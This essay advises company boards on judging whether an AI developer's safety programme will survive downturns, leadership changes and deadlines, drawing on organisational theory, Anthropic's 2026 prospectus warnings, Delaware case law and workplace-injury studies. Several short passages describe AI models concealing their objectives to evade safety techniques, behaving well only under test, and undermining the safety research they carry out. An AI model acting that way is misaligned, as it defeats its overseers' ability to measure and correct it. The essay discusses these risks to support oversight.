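# How Boards Can Tell Whether a Company's AI Safety Programme Will Last

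## What makes a safety programme a permanent institution?

A frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually has staff whose job is to keep its systems from causing harm. They test models before release, study how models go wrong, and draft the company's rules for putting a model on sale. The company's safety programme consists of these staff and the money, computing power and procedures it gives them.

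AI safety programmes are young, and some have already shrunk or disappeared. OpenAI, for example, has dissolved more than one safety team. A director of an AI company sees public statements, a budget and an organisation chart, which all describe the present. The director must judge how much of the programme will remain after a bad year.

### Boards, budgets and compute

A board of directors oversees a company, while managers, led by the chief executive, hire staff, build products and spend the money. Under the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, directors review the annual budget and business plan, oversee major investments, and decide how much risk, and of what kind, the company will accept. They also choose the chief executive and, when necessary, replace them. In some countries executives and outside directors sit on a single board, while in others a supervisory board of outsiders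 oversees a management board. In both systems directors depend heavily on information from managers, so the OECD wants them to check that the company's information systems are sound.

Directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, though the OECD also expects them to deal fairly with workers, customers and affected communities. It recommends legal protection for directors who decide diligently and in good faith, even when a decision has clear short-term costs. Where the law follows that advice, a board that approves expensive safety work on good information is largely protected from shareholder lawsuits.

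Companies typically start work on the annual budget some months before the financial year. The finance department circulates assumptions about income, heads of department ask for staff and money, and the chief executive decides between their requests and takes a plan to the board. Once the year starts, managers compare the plan with actual income every month or quarter and draw up a new forecast. If income falls short, they freeze hiring, postpone projects or move money between departments. The board sees many of these revisions only as changes in large totals, so a safety team that accounts for one per cent of spending can lose half its money between two board meetings without noticeably changing any figure the directors read.

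A frontier AI company needs a separate budget for compute, the computing power it uses to train, test, study and run AI models, partly because it uses so much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million). Its central estimates were about 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $6 billion on compute in 2024. The company's revenue that year was around $3.7 billion.

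The other reason is that companies cannot quickly turn money into compute. They arrange for chips and data centres well in advance, so over a few months the total is close to fixed, and one team can get more only if another gets less. Serving customers is the largest competing use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers and found that the final training run of a new model takes only a small part of research compute, and that companies at the frontier spend heavily on experiments. Safety researchers need the same chips as the people running those experiments. They can keep every salary and still lose the compute they need, even in a very good year, if a successful product draws chips away from research.

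### Permanence as survival

A risk acknowledgement is a company's public statement that its products or research could cause serious harm, such as the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. It does not oblige the company to spend anything. A safety programme does cost money, but the company can close it within a year or two of setting it up. A safety programme is a permanent institution if it keeps its resources and authority through changes of leadership, strategy and finances.

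It is more useful to define permanence by the events a safety programme has to survive, since an organisation chart cannot show it. The obvious event is a fall in revenue. If revenue drops by a fifth and managers cut every department by a fifth, the programme has survived if its staff can still do the work the company assigned them. It has not survived if it loses half its money, or if it keeps its staff but gives up the tests that need the most compute.

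A safety programme may also be at risk when a leader leaves, if it depended on that person's conviction. A founder or chief scientist who cares about safety can build a large team just by asking for one, but the successor who inherits its budget may not care as much.

A competitive deadline can also put a safety programme under pressure, even while income is rising. If a rival announces a model, managers may want to respond within weeks while the safety staff ask for another month of tests. The staff's funding may be secure, but their authority depends on whether they can still delay the release and whether anyone who wants to go ahead must openly overrule them.

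A programme that has survived one of these events may still fail at another. A programme that began during a boom, under the current leader, has not yet been tested by a downturn or a change of leader, however large it is.

The definition draws heavily on the sociologist Philip Selznick, who distinguished organisations from institutions in *Leadership in Administration* (1957). Selznick described an organisation as "an expendable tool" (quoted in Besharov and Khurana, 2012, *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*). It becomes an institution when people infuse it "with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". The practical test, according to AcaWiki's summary of the book, is whether members discard the structure once it becomes less efficient. A company that keeps a safety team because it is the cheapest way to reassure customers has a tool, and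 will drop the team when it finds a cheaper way. The company is nearer to having an institution if engineers in the product teams would themselves regard an untested release as bad work.

Few organisations become permanent institutions. *Guardians of Public Value* (Boin, Fahy and 't Hart, 2020) applies Selznick's criteria to public bodies such as the BBC and the physics laboratory CERN. To qualify, a body needs a distinct identity and competence, a reputation strong enough that outsiders support it when it is in trouble, and the capacity to adapt. The book reports that most public organisations die, a sizeable number within ten years, and that only a handful of the survivors meet these criteria. A team inside a company is probably worse placed than a public body, because no statute protects it and the people who set its budget can close it at short notice. It is therefore sensible for a board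 to start by assuming that a safety programme will not last unless something specific holds it in place. Conviction alone is not enough. Selznick held that values depend on "mundane administrative arrangements", which for a safety programme would include budgets, hiring rights and the power to stop a release.

### Structures without substance

A company can have those arrangements on paper but do very little to put them into practice. In the classic explanation, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because courts, investors, governments and the public expect a responsible organisation to have them, whether or not they improve the work. One of their examples is that organisations create safety rules and departments, and put up No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement", to avoid charges of negligence.

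Meeting outside expectations conflicts with efficiency, because whatever the organisation spends on it counts as pure cost in efficiency terms. Organisations usually respond by decoupling, which means letting what they do differ from their formal policy. Managers hand the work to professionals and do not look at it closely. Goals become vague, and figures on results disappear from view; Meyer and Rowan remark that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them. Inspection becomes a formality. Outsiders go along with this, and Meyer and Rowan list boards of trustees among those who accept credentials and vague goals at face value. In an AI company, the equivalent would be a report to the board that counts evaluations run and papers published but omits how often the findings changed a release.

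A department adopted for appearances may still last. Meyer and Rowan argue that meeting outside expectations brings an organisation support and helps it survive. But this protects the department's existence rather than its work, and the protection weakens if investors or governments stop caring. The theory may also fit AI companies only partly. Its best cases are schools and hospitals, whose results are hard to judge, and Meyer and Rowan expected efficiency to matter more where buyers can inspect the product. Customers of a frontier AI company can see at once whether a model is capable, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether it is safe, so decoupling of formal structure from actual work is likely mainly on the safety side.

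Decoupling also affects promises about money. Westphal and Zajac studied large US corporations that adopted programmes to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders were pressing them to show control over their managers. Some companies carried out the programmes, while others adopted them formally but let them remain "more symbolic than substantive". The situation resembles that of a safety pledge because a company under pressure adopts a plan for its money, and outsiders may treat the plan as if it had already been carried out.

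A gap of this kind can arise without deceit. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures let practice diverge from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. A safety team that never got the chips it was promised has the same shortage either way, but the cause affects how a director can fix it.

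A company can fail to do what its policy requires, but it can also do everything required and still miss the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this second failure a gap between means and ends. They consider it the more common and consequential form today, and expect it to leave organisations with ever more complex structures, constant reform and resources diverted from their core goals. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both kinds of gap among 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some struggled or failed to carry out their plans, while others planned routinely but with only a loose connection to the charity's purpose.

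In AI, the second pattern might be a company that runs every test in its safety policy before every release and documents the results, but whose tests cannot detect a model that behaves well only under test. An auditor would report full compliance. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014), which discusses sustainability standards, locates this problem in fields where practices, causes and performance are hard to understand, and describes a trade-off between compliance and achievement. AI safety is such a field. A board that responds to doubts by enforcing the existing policy more strictly may close the gap between policy and practice without narrowing the gap between practice and safety. It may even widen the second gap if staff lose the freedom to change a test that does not work.

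### Why safety spending is easy to cut

Safety work is more vulnerable to cost-cutting than the work of most other departments. Cutting it produces an immediate saving that appears in the accounts, while the harm it prevents is uncertain, may be years away, and would fall partly on people outside the company.

Suppose a safety programme costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It prevents $100 million of expected damage a year, twice what it costs. But if the company would bear only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest, the programme is worth only $20 million a year to the company, which appears to gain $30 million a year by closing it. The company breaks even only if it bears half the damage, so liability law can matter as much to the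 programme's survival as whether people at the company believe in it.

Closing a safety programme will tend to look like the right decision afterwards. The chance of five years without an accident is about 97.5 per cent with the programme and about 95 per cent without it, so the executive who closed it will very probably see nothing go wrong, and may have moved on before anything does. By contrast, if a sales department lost half its staff, the effect would show within a quarter or two.

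Not all safety work is this exposed. Customers notice when a company neglects the work that stops a model from leaking their data or giving embarrassing answers. Research on rare or future harms is more vulnerable because no customer is asking for it, and it also concerns the gravest of the acknowledged risks.

### When a programme should end

A programme can become permanent by giving up some of its effectiveness. Selznick's best-known case is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government corporation that Congress chartered in 1933 to develop a poor river basin. As Besharov and Khurana retell it, the Authority ran its agricultural work through local agencies and so won powerful allies, who helped it survive long enough to build up its electricity business. But these alliances also led it to defend the interests of relatively prosperous farmers and to oppose conservation policies that it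 was meant to promote. A safety team could likewise keep its budget by never objecting to a release.

Age and reputation bring a further hazard. Boin and colleagues observe that established institutions attract less scrutiny than other organisations and receive more forgiveness when they fail. They rightly count this as a benefit to the institution, but a board that relies on the safety staff to find problems has reason to keep checking their work even after everyone trusts them.

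Closing a team can also be the right decision. A team formed to design a test for one hazard has no reason to continue once the test runs before every release and someone else maintains it. Boin and colleagues treat adaptation as part of what makes an institution, and a programme that could never close a team would adapt poorly. The board needs to find out who does the work now, how many people and how much compute they have, and whether they can hold up a release as their predecessors could. If managers say the work has moved but cannot name the person now responsible for it, the board should treat the closure as a cut to the programme.

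## What does a company's admission of risk tell its board?

Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it must register them with the securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form for a first sale, usually Form S-1, contains the prospectus that buyers receive. The prospectus lists "risk factors", which SEC rules describe as the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. Once its shares are listed on an exchange, the company updates the risk factors in its annual report, Form 10-K. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its most formal acknowledgement of risk so far in a list of risk factors.

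### Why companies list so many risks

A risk factor describes a risk to the investor. If a product might injure strangers, the company has to mention that danger only to the extent that the injuries could cost it money, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers.

Lawyers favour long lists of risks because adding a warning takes little effort, while leaving out a risk could bring a lawsuit. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering and lost money can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or a misleading omission. They do not have to show that anyone meant to deceive them. They can sue the directors as well as the company, although a director who investigated with reasonable care has a defence. If the prospectus warned of what went wrong, the company can argue that buyers knew about the risk. Courts are also reluctant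 to find a forecast misleading when specific warnings accompanied it. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting "inherently defensive".

A warning protects the company only if it was accurate at the time. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's shareholders sue over a warning that misuse of users' data could harm the business. They alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the legal question. An AI company takes a similar legal risk if it warns that its models "could" evade their controls when they have already done so. Before approving a warning, a director can check the company's incident log to see whether anything described as a possibility has already happened.

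### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and about 30 per cent of the text, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. They fill about 38 of the 277 pages of the filing by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. But Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common, so a director can learn little from length alone.

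In its gravest warning, a single sentence, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in full in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording matters because Anthropic reports the concern without adopting it as its own estimate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much blunter elsewhere, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

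Several less dramatic warnings are more useful to a director because they describe weaknesses in the safety programme itself. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A model that pursued the wrong goals could therefore damage the work meant to catch it. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment, meaning how far their behaviour matches what developers intend. Its models could also develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

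Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. That gives the company less financial reason to prevent one, since other people would bear any losses it couldn't pay for. It would also have no insurer requiring better safety work as a condition of full cover.

The prospectus gives a board much less information about money. In the September draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, though it had said separately that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one sample week. The draft described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said that the company had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

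The October filing does describe a legal duty. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty does not set a level of safety spending. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce it, so a member of the public harmed by a model could not. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

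A board should read the financial warnings alongside the safety ones. Anthropic has signed contracts for chips and data centres that it cannot cancel. Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, puts them at roughly $500 billion, while Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Many of its customers can stop spending at any time. If revenue fell, Anthropic would still owe these payments, and managers would have to look for savings in the budgets they could still change, including safety. The danger is not immediate, because Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

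### Candour and its critics

Anthropic presents its frankness as part of its purpose. In a letter to prospective shareholders quoted by Boston 25 News, the founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". They said they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Anthropic also expects the market to reward reliable and secure systems.

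Admitting risk can also harm a company. Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than less transparent competitors, according to Lansing, and Chakravorti notes its warning that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation". The State of AI, a news site, argues that talking about existential risk used to help Anthropic's brand and carried little risk for the company, whereas a company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. That is a fair reason to think that Anthropic means what it says. However, the company is exposed to these harms whether it spends a great deal on safety or nothing, so its candour is better evidence of what its leaders believe than of what they will fund.

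Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, complains that harms appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document about the harms to everyone else, stating who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Hiltzik argues in the Los Angeles Times that good intentions can change even when they appear in an official document. He compares them with Google's motto "Don't be evil". Seven years after Google sold its first shares, the Federal Trade Commission charged it with deceiving consumers about their privacy. Anthropic says it tries to reduce the risks, but gives "no assurance that our efforts will be successful".

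The critics are right that the warnings don't commit a company to anything. It could close its safety programme the day after the sale without breaking a promise. It would probably have to revise the warnings, but only to make them stronger.

Investors did not force Anthropic to address the risks either. In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office manages the city's pension funds, urged the company to delay its offering until it had dealt with concerns about safety and governance. According to Reuters' *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*, the funds had invested about $7 million of their more than $325 billion in Anthropic. A month later the company priced its shares at $83 each, which would bring it about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers could read the warnings but had little power to attach conditions, because the co-founders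 keep a narrow majority of the ordinary votes.

### How common and how specific are such warnings?

Most large companies now warn investors about AI, though the figures depend on what researchers count. The largest study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Maastricht University, 2025), covers more than 30,000 annual reports filed over five years by more than 7,000 US-listed companies. The share of these companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024.

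The share is higher among the biggest companies. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found AI-related risks in 72 per cent of the annual reports that companies in the S&P 500 share index had filed by mid-August 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2023. A later release, PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), put the 2025 figure at 83 per cent. The accounting firm EY (2025) applied a stricter test to the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, and found that 36 per cent gave AI its own risk factor, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. The Autonomy Institute found new or expanded AI warnings in 380 of 503 annual reports from 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*.

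Directors can no longer learn much about any one company from an admission that more than four in five large companies make. Detailed warnings would be more useful, but many in the Maastricht sample were generic or gave little information about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. EY found new risk factors covering topics such as regulation, cybersecurity and reputation, which could apply to almost any business that uses software. Anthropic's statement that its tests may become less reliable is far more specific, and a board can ask for evidence on it.

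The companies in EY's sample that named a board committee for AI chose among audit, risk, technology, compliance and nominating committees, and no type accounted for half. Few directors have disclosed expertise in AI. In the S&P 500 figures that PR Newswire published, only 2.7 per cent had done so in 2025, compared with 27 per cent for cybersecurity. Investors seem to want more than they are getting. In surveys reported in Glass Lewis' *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), 65 per cent of US investors wanted every company to disclose clearly how its board oversees AI, and 49 per cent wanted that responsibility written into a committee charter or similar document.

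### What the law expects of directors who know

An admission has more effect on the directors' own legal position. Anthropic, like most large US companies, is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's courts decide what duties its directors have.

The leading case, from 1996, involved Caremark, a health-care company that had pleaded guilty to a crime over payments to doctors and paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that important information reaches them. Delaware's Supreme Court set out the test more fully in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either way, shareholders must prove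 bad faith by showing that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

For two decades shareholders hardly ever won on these grounds. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave them more hope. In 2015, three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. The company's managers had food-safety procedures, and government inspectors visited its plants. But according to the shareholders who sued, the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, and the board's minutes gave no sign that the directors ever heard about them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed, holding that the managers' procedures did not fulfil the board's own duty to oversee a "mission critical" risk.

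A lower Delaware court reasoned the same way about Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the directors accepted managers' assurances after the first crash and treated it largely as a publicity problem. The court allowed the case to continue, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

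Safety is plausibly mission critical for a company that sells frontier AI models. A director who approved a prospectus warning of catastrophe would struggle to claim they didn't know the risk was central. But shareholders suing the board would still have to show that it made no real effort to monitor the risk, or that it knew of particular warning signs and ignored them. Allen described this kind of claim as possibly "the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

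The SolarWinds case shows how much a board can neglect without being liable. Hackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software and used it to reach customers, including US government agencies. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack became known. A Delaware judge dismissed their case in 2022. He accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business but found no sign of bad faith, and he stressed that the directors had not let the company break the law.

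Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk when no one broke a law. Many AI safety failures might once have fallen into that category, but fewer will now because California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A board that let its company ignore its own framework would be in a position more like that of Blue Bell's directors than that of SolarWinds'.

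None of these cases requires a company to spend a particular amount on safety. A board that received regular reports, discussed them and recorded its reasons for halving the safety programme would probably have done its legal duty. The law may even encourage the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, since a committee and a full set of minutes protect directors whether or not the safety staff have enough chips. Even so, a regular place on the agenda gives the staff a chance to tell the board about a shortage before it does damage.

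### Matching each risk to an owner and a budget

A board can use the company's own warnings to test its safety programme. For each serious risk in the prospectus or annual report, directors can ask managers for the name of the person responsible, the budget line that pays for the work, and the date someone senior last reviewed it. Managers should be able to answer within a few days, because a company that is managing a risk already has this information. The table applies the test to four of Anthropic's warnings. Its entries illustrate adequate answers and do not describe Anthropic's actual arrangements.

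| Admitted risk | Owner | Budget line | Last review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models conceal their objectives, making alignment harder to measure | Head of alignment testing | Staff and compute for inventing new tests, apart from the cost of running old ones | Date of the last study of what the tests miss |
| Models do much of the company's coding and safety research | Executive in charge of monitoring models inside the company | Monitoring tools and human checks | Date of the last report on misbehaviour in internal use |
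| New models arrive faster than staff can evaluate them | Person with authority to delay a release | Compute for tests before release | Date of the last release that left too little time for tests |
| A disaster exceeds the available insurance | Chief financial officer | Insurance premiums and reserves | Date of the last estimate of uninsured losses |

A risk without an owner is the most worrying result, and "everyone is responsible for safety" means the risk has no owner. If one executive is listed as the owner of nearly every risk, the board should ask who does the daily work. A budget line called "research" is too broad to show whether safety work has been cut. A review date shows only that a meeting took place, so directors should also ask what the company changed as a result.

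Some risks will have no budget because the company has decided to accept them. That can be reasonable, as long as a named person made the decision and the board knows why. Anthropic, for example, admits the risk that a rival's accident will damage the whole industry, but can do only a little about it.

The best time for the exercise is before each annual report, when lawyers are revising the risk factors anyway. The board can then compare the new answers with last year's. If the company has strengthened a warning but cut the corresponding budget line, the directors should ask the chief executive to explain before they approve the report.

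## What happens to safety work when money, compute or time is short?

Outsiders cannot yet measure how a bad year affects AI safety programmes, because the programmes are young and companies keep their budgets private. Economists have measured how it affects workplace safety in factories, warehouses and mines. Many US employers have to log every work injury that needs more than first aid, and researchers can match these logs with the employers' accounts. If a company short of money cuts maintenance, training or supervision, its injury rate should rise.

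### Debt, cash and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched 43,721 annual injury records from 25,380 US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. Because 7,918 of the workplaces appeared more than once, they could compare each of those with itself as its owner's finances changed. When the owner's debt rose by 22 per cent of its assets (one standard deviation), the injury rate was about 5.6 per cent higher the next year. The rate of injuries that made an employee miss at least a day's work was 6.5 per cent higher. Earlier studies had found smaller changes in injury rates after government inspections that ended in a penalty.

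Debt may not be the cause of the injuries, since bad managers could both borrow too much and neglect safety. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 US law briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent. The credit crisis that began in 2007 hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due in 2008. Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers could pass to their other businesses. Injuries broadly fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at companies with a lot of debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowers the injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent. The oil test covers only 19 producers, and Cohn and Wardlaw cannot exclude every other explanation. But any other explanation would have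 to account for the same pattern in three unconnected events.

By contrast, an earlier and smaller study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that a company can cut spending in ways that injure more people without breaking any rule. If they are right, a board that sees only compliance reports could miss the increase in injuries entirely.

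When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its creditors gain influence over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that the cost-cutting creditors demand makes workplaces more dangerous. AI companies that borrow to pay for data centres could face similar pressure.

Nearly all of this research counts injuries to employees, whereas an AI accident would mostly harm other people. There is less evidence on harm to customers, but it shows a similar pattern. Cohn and Wardlaw cite studies in which airlines with lower profit margins had more serious accidents, and companies with more debt were more likely to recall a product.

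A company under strain typically has only perhaps a tenth more injuries, which suggests that managers trim safety work in many small ways and seldom abolish it. A board that waits for a proposal to close the safety programme may therefore never vote on the smaller cuts that weaken it.

### Hitting the quarterly target

Managers may cut spending to meet an earnings target even when the company has plenty of cash. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked 401 financial executives what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80 per cent said it would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent said it would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Only 8 per cent said it would change its accounting assumptions.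 At technology companies, 90 per cent said they would cut discretionary spending and 72 per cent said they would delay a project, although only about 40 technology executives answered.

One finance chief told Graham and colleagues that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but cannot easily challenge what it does in the ordinary course of business. A safety team's budget is similarly easy to cut, because the accounts will still be accurate and no auditor will mention the cut to the board.

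The executives also considered a project that would return 16 per cent when capital cost the company 12 per cent. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80 per cent if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59 per cent if the project would make it miss them by ten cents a share. The questions were hypothetical, but executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to destroy value, so they could well be more willing to do so than their answers suggest.

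*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined whether workplace injuries are higher when companies strain to meet analysts' earnings forecasts. It used 35,350 annual injury records from workplaces belonging to 868 companies, collected between 2002 and 2011 by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Companies that exactly meet or narrowly beat forecasts have often strained to do so, and they had about 12 per cent more injuries than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5 to 15 per cent after allowing for other factors. Injuries were higher where the companies had cut discretionary spending and where employees were producing more.

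*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel's own summary, suggests that managers and workers more likely lose sight of safety when a target is close. These figures do not show that anyone decided to make work more dangerous. The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, because governments may refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. In all three settings, people outside management could penalise the company soon after an injury. Few outsiders can do that to an AI company that skimps on research into rare harms.

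### After a stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it matters whether a listing makes a company less safe. Researchers disagree.

In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) followed 4,257 US coal mines to see what happened when a listed company bought a mine or the mine's owner went public. Violations that inspectors judged unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57 per cent, but those most likely to cause one did not increase. Deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average. The mines also produced 13.2 per cent more coal per hour of work, worth about $3.2 million a year to the average mine. Gilje and Wittry kept the main finding in their 2022 revision but no longer described the decline in safety as dramatic.

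The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders in a listed company cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management, so when prices fall, managers try to prove themselves by raising output and take risks that will probably not materialise while they are in charge. Listed companies' mines, but not private companies' mines, also became less safe when a government inspection office moved further away.

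Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, using injury records from many industries. Private companies averaged 8.4 injuries per 100 employees. Listed companies had about one fewer after allowing for industry, state, size and finances, according to the paper's appendix. Liang and colleagues attribute this to greater scrutiny. Journalists write more about safety at listed companies, and regulators fine these companies more heavily and inspect them more often outside the normal routine. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

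Two further studies leave the matter open. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 per cent at 244 listed companies after private equity firms bought them and took them off the stock market. But the new owners also changed how the companies worked and collected more information about them, so leaving the market may have had little to do with the improvement. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2022) found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed.

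The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Liang and colleagues counted ordinary injuries, which are frequent and hard to hide. Gilje and Wittry found that precautions against unlikely accidents weakened. Outside scrutiny could well reduce the harm that outsiders can see, while managers under pressure cut spending where outsiders can't see it. None of these researchers tested that explanation directly. If it is correct, a newly listed AI company would take more care to prevent data leaks and embarrassing answers, but less care to prevent rare disasters.

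AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, which gives boards a reason to check their safety budgets. A lower share price makes new capital more expensive, shrinks the value of employees' share awards and leaves investors less patient about profits, even though it does not reduce revenue. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether safety budgets have been cut, because any cuts would probably be in companies' plans for 2027, which they will not publish in detail. A director can ask to see the safety lines in drafts of the plan from before and after shares fell.

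### When business is too good

Rising prices can also make work more dangerous. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines during swings in world commodity prices. High prices bring in money that could pay for safety, but they also make every hour of lost production more expensive. The second effect was generally stronger, so injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially when prices rose. Injuries fell only when a mine gained cash without a change in the value of its own output. This does not contradict Gilje and Wittry, who measured the gap between listed and private owners, not the overall level of danger.

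When demand for an AI company's models grows, the company has more money for safety staff, but it also loses more revenue from each month of delay and from each chip that runs safety experiments instead of serving customers. Neither OpenAI nor Google was short of money for tests in early 2025. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety documentation some weeks later.

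### Budget cuts at Texas City

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports on an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 that killed 15 people and injured 180. In 1999 a senior BP executive ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*. The NZ Herald reported that executives ordered another 25 per cent cut in 2004, despite growing warnings about safety.

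Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that to make the savings, managers cut the refinery's training posts by nearly 75 per cent and reduced control-room staff. In 1999 they removed one of the two operators who watched the controls for the unit that later exploded and a neighbouring unit. Two years later they gave the remaining operator a third unit to watch. An organisation chart from 2004 would still have shown a training department and a staffed control room, although neither could do what it had done in 1998.

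*CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007) reports that BP's managers already had internal audits and earlier investigations that identified many of the problems. A BP spokesman disputed the role of money, telling EHS Today that the company's own investigation had not named funding or budget decisions among the root causes. BP did accept that it could have prevented the accident, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*.

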